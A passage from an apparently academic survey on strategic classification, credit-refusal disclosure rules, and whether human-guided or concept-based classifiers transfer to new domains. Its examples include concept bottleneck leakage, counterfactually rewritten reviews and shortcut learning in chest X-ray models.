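Ghalme and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation based on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Each simulated applicant estimated the lender's rule from a sample of other people's features and the decisions they received. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few examples, the lender refused roughly half of the good applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule. People with few contacts may therefore do worse than equally reliable people who know many other borrowers.

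This simulation took its labels from Prosper's own risk scores, so it did not measure actual repayment. The price of opacity can also be negative, since wrong guesses sometimes stop unreliable applicants from passing. This measure compares secrecy with disclosure for a lender that has already adjusted its rule for gaming. A lender that could keep an unadjusted rule completely secret would face no gaming.

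Later work extended the argument to repeated decisions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), applicants see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, with each rule counting γ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, or by the largest number of different profiles that applicants can make look the same, depending on the situation. These results assume that some fixed rule would make no mistakes if applicants responded to it, and they do not show that an ordinary lender would do this badly.

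A lender can also disclose part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a lender that announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. The paper assumes that applicants are cautious and make a change only if it would get them accepted under every rule in the set. In general, neither full disclosure nor full secrecy gives the best accuracy. With the right set, accuracy can be higher than if nobody responded to the rule, because several linear rules together can separate groups that no single linear rule can.

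Partial disclosure would help in the example where half of the applicants cannot move. Suppose the real threshold is 60%, but the lender says only that it lies between 60% and 80%. Cautious applicants below 60% cannot reach 80%, so they stay put and the lender refuses them. Everyone above 60% passes, whether or not they move. The lender makes every decision correctly, compared with 90% under full disclosure. But reliable borrowers may still make unnecessary changes, and the method fails if an applicant at 50% takes a chance and moves to 60%. Hikri and Rosenfeld's experiments used simulated behaviour, so they do not show how cautious real applicants would be.

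### What American lenders must tell refused applicants

American lenders cannot keep their reasons for refusing credit completely secret. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a refusal notice must either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to the reasons if they ask within 60 days. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that an applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score.

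The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on these duties, *Comment for 1002.9*, which was still in place in 2026. It says that lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and that these must accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit. But lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

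Under the commentary, one acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The example below uses invented figures.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Average age of accounts | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Late payments | 150 | 160 | 10 |

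The lender would list the debt ratio first. Ranking factors is easy with a score like FICO's, because each factor contributes its own points. When factors interact in a model, there is no obvious way to divide the score among them, though the commentary also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results.

If a lender used a credit score in deciding to refuse credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. Listing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

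The CFPB had also issued guidance for lenders that use AI. A 2022 circular explained that the notice requirements still applied to decisions based on complex algorithms, as the law firm Krieg DeVault notes in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (CFPB, 2023) covered how these lenders should use the agency's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, and the remaining commentary makes no exception for complex models.

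These duties require only partial disclosure. A refused applicant might learn that the debt ratio was the problem, but not what ratio would have been acceptable or whether paying off debt would help more than getting a higher credit limit. Applicants can use the notice to start improving their credit or gaming the score, but they may still fall short of a threshold they cannot see.

### Transparency to the lender and disclosure to applicants

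Disclosing a model's rule can make the model less accurate in use, so transparency and transfer can conflict. The conflict depends on who can see the rule. If a lender understood its own logistic regression completely but told applicants nothing, the model's transparency would not directly help them game it. Replacing the model with a neural network would not prevent gaming, since applicants could still learn from other people's results which changes raise the score.

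In the example with the published 60% threshold, the lender can predict its errors even though the model's accuracy does not carry over to the new conditions. If it knows the rule and the applicants' costs, it can work out in advance that the 200 applicants between 40% and 60% will move above the threshold and that it will wrongly accept them. If it hides the rule, it also has to guess what applicants believe the rule is. Ghalme and colleagues argue that a lender that keeps applicants uninformed therefore leaves itself uninformed too.

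## Classifiers trained to rely on the features people use

Publishing a credit score's rule can make the score less accurate, but in other settings a more understandable model might work better under new conditions. People recognise a basketball in a gym, a cartoon or a shop window because they look at the ball and ignore its surroundings. A classifier that relied on the same features should be easier to understand and keep working when the surroundings change. Researchers have tested this idea on everyday objects, birds and film reviews. They reported better results on data from other sources each time, but they had also given the classifier information from people that the ordinary classifier did not get.

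### Steering a network towards the object

In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization* (2020), Zunino, Bargal and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs by the object instead of the background. They used about 25,000 photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection, which includes human-drawn outlines of the objects. The photographs covered ten classes, such as horses, buses and skateboards.

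Training was ordinary except in every fifth pass through the data, when the program computed a GradCAM saliency map for the correct class of each photograph. If the map's highest point lay on the object, the program kept the network's activations wherever the map was positive and set the others to zero. If the highest point lay elsewhere, the program kept only the activations inside the human outline.

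The method adds no term to the loss. Let a be the activations of the network's last block, m the mask of ones and zeros, h the remaining layers and y the correct class. In the guided passes, the loss is

ℓ(h(m · a), y) instead of ℓ(h(a), y).

A network that recognises skateboards by the pavement gets a high loss when the mask hides the pavement, so training strengthens its response to the skateboard itself. The saliency map only determines which mask each photograph gets, so the loss does not directly reward a better map. Some background information can survive the mask, because each activation in the last block depends on a large part of the photograph.

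The guided networks classified 62.04% of held-out COCO photographs correctly, and the ordinary ones 61.87%. Zunino and colleagues then tested both on six kinds of image that had supplied no training data: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. The guided networks did better on all six. Their accuracy averaged about 51%, a relative gain of 2.56%, or roughly 1.3 percentage points. Networks trained on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of photographs, showed a similar pattern.

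The gain is not much larger than the effect of changing the settings. When Zunino and colleagues applied the masks at an earlier block or less often, the average across the six kinds of image varied between about 50.4% and 51.3%. They report this comparison only for these test domains, and their main experiment used the settings that scored best. If they chose the settings from these results, part of the gain may be luck.

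They also tested whether the guided networks were more explainable. By an automatic measure, the guided network had the better-placed saliency map for 1,321 held-out photographs. Crowd workers compared the two maps for each of these, and a majority preferred the guided network's map for 887 (67%). The workers saw only photographs on which the guided network had done better by the automatic measure, so the result does not show how often people would prefer its maps in general. They judged whether the explanations looked right but did not have to predict either network's output, so the study did not test whether the explanations gave people foresight.

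How well a classifier transfers may also have little to do with how well its saliency maps match the features people use. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) also used masks during training, which improved accuracy when the distribution of test images had shifted. But the improvement did not correspond closely to how well the saliency maps matched the features an expert had marked as important. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. For example, a colour cast over a whole photograph is a possible shortcut that no outline can exclude.

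### Predicting named concepts before the label

A concept bottleneck model builds the features people use into its structure. One part of the model, g, estimates a list of named concepts from the input, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. The other part, f, predicts the label from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks. In the version that trains both parts together, the model minimises

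Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ],

where cᵢⱼ is the correct value of concept j for example i, and L_Y and L_C measure the errors on the label and the concepts. A larger λ makes the concepts count for more, and with λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tried finishing g before fitting f to its estimates (sequential training), and fitting f to the correct concepts instead (independent training).

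The structure lets users correct the model. In a test on knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's estimates of two of the ten concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint space, with a radiologist's values. The model's typical error in grading arthritis fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

For birds, Koh and colleagues used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 attributes as concepts. The attribute labels were noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. To test robustness, they cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained a new set of models on these pictures. In the training pictures, each species had its own kind of background, such as a forest path for the black-billed cuckoo. They shuffled the backgrounds in the test pictures, so the cuckoo might appear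 in a coffee shop. The last column shows the results of this test.

| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models were worse on the original photographs but 13 to 15 points better when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so the training pictures show it against several backgrounds. A network could still use the background as a shortcut, because each background belonged to one species and so determined all of its attributes. But to predict black wings this way, it would have to memorise the backgrounds of every black-winged species, while the wings themselves offer a single visible cue.

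The improvement is much larger than in the experiment with object outlines. However, the bottleneck models still misclassified almost half of the birds, and their error on individual concepts was about twice as high as on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment. They warned that robustness depends on the concepts and the kind of shift, and said they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

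*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes tests in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, after training on pictures where waterbirds usually appear over water. Models retrained with only bird-related concepts stayed accurate on unusual combinations, such as a landbird over water. Models retrained with only background concepts lost 7.5 to 11.7 points of accuracy on the worst groups, while their accuracy on the training groups hardly changed. "Aquatic background" is as easy to read as "webbed feet", so readable concepts alone do not make a model robust.

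The same tests show a danger in editing a model after training, as the physician did with the pneumonia model. When the researchers deleted the background concepts without retraining, one kind of bottleneck model improved by about 40 points on landbirds over water but lost about 53 points on waterbirds over water. A linear bottleneck model stopped distinguishing the two classes because it had relied almost entirely on the background.

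### Hidden information in the concepts

A concept score can carry information that its name does not express. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. A person reads both as "yes", but f can use the difference to tell the two species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which knowing the correct concepts does not help predict the label, yet a bottleneck model trained on these concepts still predicted it accurately. Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in joint training in 2021, and Mahinpei and colleagues later found it in sequential training.

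Leakage appears to be considerable in the bird data. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time. A concept bottleneck model trained on species-level attributes reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model, a variant that stores extra numbers for each concept, reached 76.9%. A model could exceed 37.5% without leakage, since a single annotator labelled each photograph and a score can record gradations that a yes-or-no label misses. But 37.5% is low enough to raise the question of where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

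Part of the answer is that every bird of a species was labelled with the same attributes. A model that recognises the species can predict all of these attributes, including leg colour when the legs are out of sight. The species-level labels agreed with what annotators saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet the models matched those labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that agreement this high is possible only if a model predicts attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

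They then limited how much of the picture could influence each concept score. With a standard network, a simple classifier could recover the species from the scores 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 43% when each score depended on a patch only 33 pixels wide, and to 16% with 9-pixel patches. Most of the extra information therefore came from outside the immediate area of the attribute. But smaller patches also made the scores less accurate as measures of the concepts, and the networks differed in more than patch size.

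Even the model with 33-pixel patches often used the wrong part of the bird. When Saralajew and colleagues trained it on species-level attributes, its strongest response was in the right place for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because it identified the species from the head and inferred the other attributes from the species. Training on the attributes of individual photographs lowered the head figure to 59% and raised the body figure to 46%. When they blurred the relevant part of the bird, the concept embedding model's concept scores fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases, and a user could not have learned why from the scores.

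Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, made leakage part of a benchmark for concept bottleneck models. If cⱼ is the correct value of a concept, ĉⱼ the model's score for it and y the label, the leakage is

max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label and I is the amount by which the concept reduces it. With 200 equally common species, H(y) is about 7.6 bits. A yes-or-no attribute that applies to half of the species supplies one bit. If the model's score takes four values, each of which picks out a different quarter of the species, it supplies two bits, and the leakage is (2 − 1)/7.6 ≈ 0.13.

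Alshami and colleagues found that models could predict both concepts and labels accurately while leaking information and relying on the wrong parts of the image. Continuous concept scores leaked more than yes-or-no scores, but models using the latter often predicted the label less accurately. Their benchmark also tests whether models detect substituted bird attributes in synthetic images. It does not measure how accurately models predict the label in a new domain, so the link between leakage and transfer remains largely untested.

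Leakage makes the result with shuffled backgrounds harder to interpret. The models in that experiment may have been more robust because they recognised wings and beaks, or because they had learned from the concept labels to recognise the whole bird. In the second case, they would have become better at ignoring backgrounds without basing their predictions on the concepts users see.

### Film reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

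Lipton worked on a method that puts people's judgement into the training data and leaves the model unchanged. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. This produced 2,440 pairs of reviews, 1,707 of them for training. Each rewrite took about five minutes.

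The method removes shortcuts by balancing them across the labels. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative. The workers have no reason to delete the word, so it also appears in the 100 rewritten versions, of which 80 are positive. In the combined data, the word occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and no longer predicts anything by itself. The workers do delete words such as "awful" when they change a review's verdict, so those words remain informative.

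Kaushik and colleagues compared models trained on a mix of original and rewritten reviews with models trained on the same number of reviews, using only originals. The table gives the accuracy of a linear model and of BERT, each trained on 3,400 reviews.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
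| Linear, half rewritten | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, half rewritten | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The linear model trained only on originals did little better than guessing on the rewritten reviews. Adding rewrites to the training data lowered both models' accuracy on the original reviews by between one and two points, but raised it on all three outside sources. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model, and training on the mixture gave better results in 14 of the 15 outside comparisons.

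The results on the outside sources are the best evidence for transfer. The rewritten test reviews came from the same pool of workers as the rewritten training reviews, so a model could also benefit from learning the workers' habits. BERT could tell originals from rewrites 77.3% of the time, which suggests that such habits exist. The comparison matched the number of reviews but not the human effort. Ordinary film reviews usually come with a rating, so a developer could collect many more of them in the time it takes to rewrite 1,700. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on 19,000 originals but did not report how those models performed on the outside sources.

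### Adding noise to the words people marked

In a follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a simple linear model to explain why a classifier might use genre at all. Let x₁ stand for the opinions in a review and x₂ for its genre. The verdict depends only on x₁, but both features share a common cause. In a special case of their model, where each feature is the sum of the common cause and its own independent variation, all with variance 1, and the verdict equals x₁ plus random noise, a regression correctly gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. If the regression can measure x₁ only with an error of variance s, the weights become

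3/(3 + 2s) for x₁ and s/(3 + 2s) for x₂.

The weights are 0.6 and 0.2 when s = 1, and equal when s = 3. Because x₁ is measured imperfectly, genre improves the regression's estimate of it. The extra weight on genre helps with film reviews but hurts with restaurant reviews, where the link between the two features may be different or absent. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in a network trained on limited text, because it represents the opinions imperfectly, but they describe the analysis as speculative.

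It does lead to a testable prediction. Noise in the words that express the opinion should make a model rely more on everything else and do worse in new domains. Noise in the other words should hurt performance on familiar reviews but help, or at least hurt less, in new domains.

Their linear sentiment model was 87.8% accurate on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp. When they replaced the words people had marked as relevant with random ones, its accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. When they replaced the other words, it fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 points on Yelp. They found no such pattern for words they selected automatically using attention, a measure of how heavily a network weights each word.

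The large drop on Yelp is unsurprising because the marked words express most of the reviewer's opinion in any review. The small rise is more informative because it suggests that the other words were misleading the model. But it did not appear in every test. In a task about pairs of sentences, noise in the unmarked words lowered BERT's accuracy on outside data by 2.3 to 5.5 points, while noise in the marked words lowered it by 21.3 to 31.5 points.

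Kaushik and colleagues also compared the human rewrites with those of a program that turns positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. BERT did better with the human rewrites, by 4.9 to 21.5 points on Amazon reviews and 1.9 to 9.5 points on Yelp. This is evidence that the workers contributed something the program could not.

Better programs may have narrowed that gap. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to produce looser rewrites that changed more of the text. Training on these improved sentiment classification both on familiar reviews and in new domains, and in some settings they worked better than the human rewrites. A minimal edit isolates what changes the label but adds little new language, so the greater variety of the looser rewrites may have compensated for their lower precision.

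### Where rewriting did not help

Rewriting was less successful in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used 8,300 sentence pairs from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's project (1,700 originals and their rewrites). They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, separately on this set, on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested each version on sentences from ten other sources.

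Training on the rewritten set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs (8,300). Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the rewritten set was less varied. It contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set.

The model trained on rewrites did worse than either of the others on one test, which adds the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. The addition doesn't change the correct answer, but many models associate negative words with contradiction. Huang and colleagues speculate that the rewrites amplified this association, which was already present in the originals. If so, people may strengthen a shortcut when they rewrite examples, even if they know which features are relevant.

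Khashabi and colleagues had found something similar in 2020 for questions about a passage of text. When the datasets were the same size and a rewrite cost as much as a new question, models trained on rewrites did about as well as or worse than models trained on new questions. Whether rewriting is worthwhile therefore depends on the task and on what else the same money could buy.

### Ordinary training as a baseline

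Gains of a few points mean little without a strong baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for methods that learn from several domains and then make predictions in a new one. For example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and sketches, then classify cartoons. The first version covered seven image datasets and nine methods. One was ordinary training, which minimises the error on all the examples together. Others take into account which domain each example comes from. CORAL, for instance, pushes a network's internal features towards the same averages and correlations in every domain.

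Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and compared three ways of choosing settings such as the learning rate, a step that many earlier papers had left unexplained.

| Data for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% |
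| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets they compared, with 85.7% against 84.5% on the one that includes cartoons. They attribute these results to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and add that the specialised methods might also improve with these.

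Choosing settings on the test domain can make a method appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a method has 20 equally good settings whose measured accuracies vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it is. That is more than the whole gain from guiding networks towards the object, though Zunino and colleagues report only a few settings, so there would have been less room for luck in their case.

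They trained their ordinary network with the same learning rate and training time as the guided one and do not describe a separate search for the ordinary network's best settings, so it is unclear whether the gain would survive one. They found that guidance still helped when they also altered the training images at random, one of the improvements that made ordinary training strong in DomainBed.

None of the nine methods in DomainBed used object outlines, concept labels or rewritten examples, so its results are not evidence against human guidance. The only extra information the specialised methods used was which domain each training example came from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that every method has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. Object outlines and rewritten reviews supply such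 an assumption from outside the data by indicating which features people expect to stay relevant.

*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) added explanation methods to DomainBed. One of its methods guides training with the network's own activation maps, so it needs no outlines from people. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on some datasets, which suggests that explanations can improve training without extra human information. But when the leading methods differ by fractions of a point, the best result may be only slightly better than ordinary training.

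### Understandable models or extra information

Unlike the standard network, the bottleneck models in the bird experiment learned from 112 concept labels per species and had to make their predictions through those concepts. Either difference could have made them more robust. Comparing four kinds of model would separate their effects.

| | Trained with concept labels | Trained without concept labels |
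|---|---|---|
| Predicts through named concepts | Concept bottleneck model | Bottleneck model that finds its own concepts |
| Predicts directly from the image | Network that predicts concepts as a side task | Standard network |

Koh and colleagues' network with the side task had the lowest error on the original photographs, at 16.2%, but they did not report its error with shuffled backgrounds. If that error had been about 48%, like that of the bottleneck models, the concept labels would explain the improvement, and an opaque network could have had the same benefit. If it had been close to the standard network's 63%, the improvement would have come from forcing predictions through the concepts. Researchers could run this comparison with existing methods, but they would also need to measure leakage, since a bottleneck that leaks is more like the network with the side task than it appears.

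The missing control for object outlines is a mask of the same size in the wrong place. Hiding part of a network's activations can reduce overfitting whatever the mask covers. If these misplaced masks improved accuracy on paintings and sketches as much as the human outlines did, the gain would not depend on the features people use.

The film reviews are the clearest evidence so far that human information can improve transfer without making a model more transparent. BERT trained on rewritten reviews has the same structure and number of weights as BERT trained on the originals, so it is no easier to simulate or decompose, yet it did better on all three outside sources. In the linear model, the rewrites also removed the large weights on words such as "horror", so a reader would find its weights more sensible. As with adversarial training, one change can make a model both more readable and more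 robust without either effect causing the other.

None of these experiments measured whether people could predict the models' outputs in the new domain. With a bottleneck model, researchers could show people the estimated concepts for birds on unfamiliar backgrounds and ask them to predict which species the model will name. Leakage should make this difficult. If the model separates crows from ravens by the second decimal of its estimate for "black wings", people who see only "yes" for that concept will not be able to predict its choice, even when it is correct.

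## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Hospitals use different scanners, text labels and ways of positioning patients. These differences unintentionally add misleading cues to X-rays, similar to the backgrounds that researchers chose deliberately in the bird experiment. A network that picks up these cues may predict diagnoses well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and poorly elsewhere. *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes generalising to new sites as the most common form of domain generalisation in medical imaging. Developers often show a saliency map beside each prediction, hoping doctors will notice when a model relies on the wrong part of the image. Researchers have tested whether such explanations can warn people that a model will fail at another hospital.

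### Pneumonia classifiers tested at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on held-out images. The table gives each network's AUC.

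| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did significantly worse at the other. Their scores in Indiana were not significantly lower than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

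The network trained at both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when Zech and colleagues scored them separately. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. About 91% of all the images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. The AUC is based on random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, and in about 73% of these pairs the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. A rule that ranks patients only by hospital gets all of those pairs right, and Zech and colleagues found that such a rule had an AUC of 0.861.

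The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore due more to the inflated first score than to a loss of skill. Of the three networks, the one trained at both hospitals still scored highest in Indiana.

### Why the hospital is a useful shortcut

A network can use the hospital's disease rate only if it can identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

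Knowing the hospital is useful because the same shadow on a lung means different things where pneumonia is common and where it is rare. By Bayes' rule,

odds of pneumonia given the shadow and the hospital = odds of pneumonia at that hospital × likelihood ratio of the shadow.

Suppose a shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. A patient with the shadow then has about a 72% chance of having pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 6% chance at NIH. A network that learns this difference is using its training data correctly. But it can overestimate the chance of pneumonia at a third hospital if the tokens there look like Mount Sinai's and pneumonia is as rare as at NIH.

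*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that a pneumonia classifier that can identify the hospital does not necessarily use that information in its predictions. The review describes how researchers removed most of the information about the hospital from a model of tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Removing such information does not guarantee better transfer. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), training a network to conceal the hospital improved its predictions at a new hospital under some shifts but not others.

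Zech and colleagues had better evidence that their classifiers relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. They drew samples of 10,000 patients each from NIH and Mount Sinai, varying each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
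| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new images from the same two hospitals, but they did not improve on images from Indiana. Scores there were lower when the two hospitals had unequal disease rates, though with so few cases this could be partly chance.

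Training on X-rays from a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

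### COVID-19 classifiers and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so a network could use any consistent difference between the sources to classify the images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from an online collection, many cropped from scientific articles, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their second dataset came from a single region of Spain but still used different collections for positive and negative cases.

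DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. When the networks were tested on the dataset they had not been trained on, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one case and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost at least roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better on the outside data. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, so different labelling was not the main cause.

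To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on published images, and the edges of the picture. The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often had different markers and borders too. This second method reveals differences between the two collections whether or not a classifier uses them. However, the classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so they must have relied on some of the changed features.

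DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The positive image's predicted probability fell too, but stayed near 99%, so the network also relied on other things. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted odds considerably.

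Explanations were useful here because the maps helped the researchers choose which features to test, and the swaps confirmed that those features mattered. But the researchers already had reason to look for a fault, because they knew how the datasets had been assembled and had seen the networks fail on outside data. They also knew that radiologists do not use a letter in the corner of an X-ray to diagnose COVID-19.

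A saliency map would be a poor way to discover shortcuts that affect the whole image, such as the colour cast mentioned earlier or differences in sharpness and contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers designed to detect only one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. These classifiers found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

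### Planting shortcuts to test the explanations

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a network has learned from real X-rays, so it is hard to say how many an explanation has missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts themselves. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate children's developmental stage from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the training images in the pre-puberty class. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background, and they repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

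They then checked that each network had learned its shortcut by adding the tag to images the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the pre-puberty class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class.

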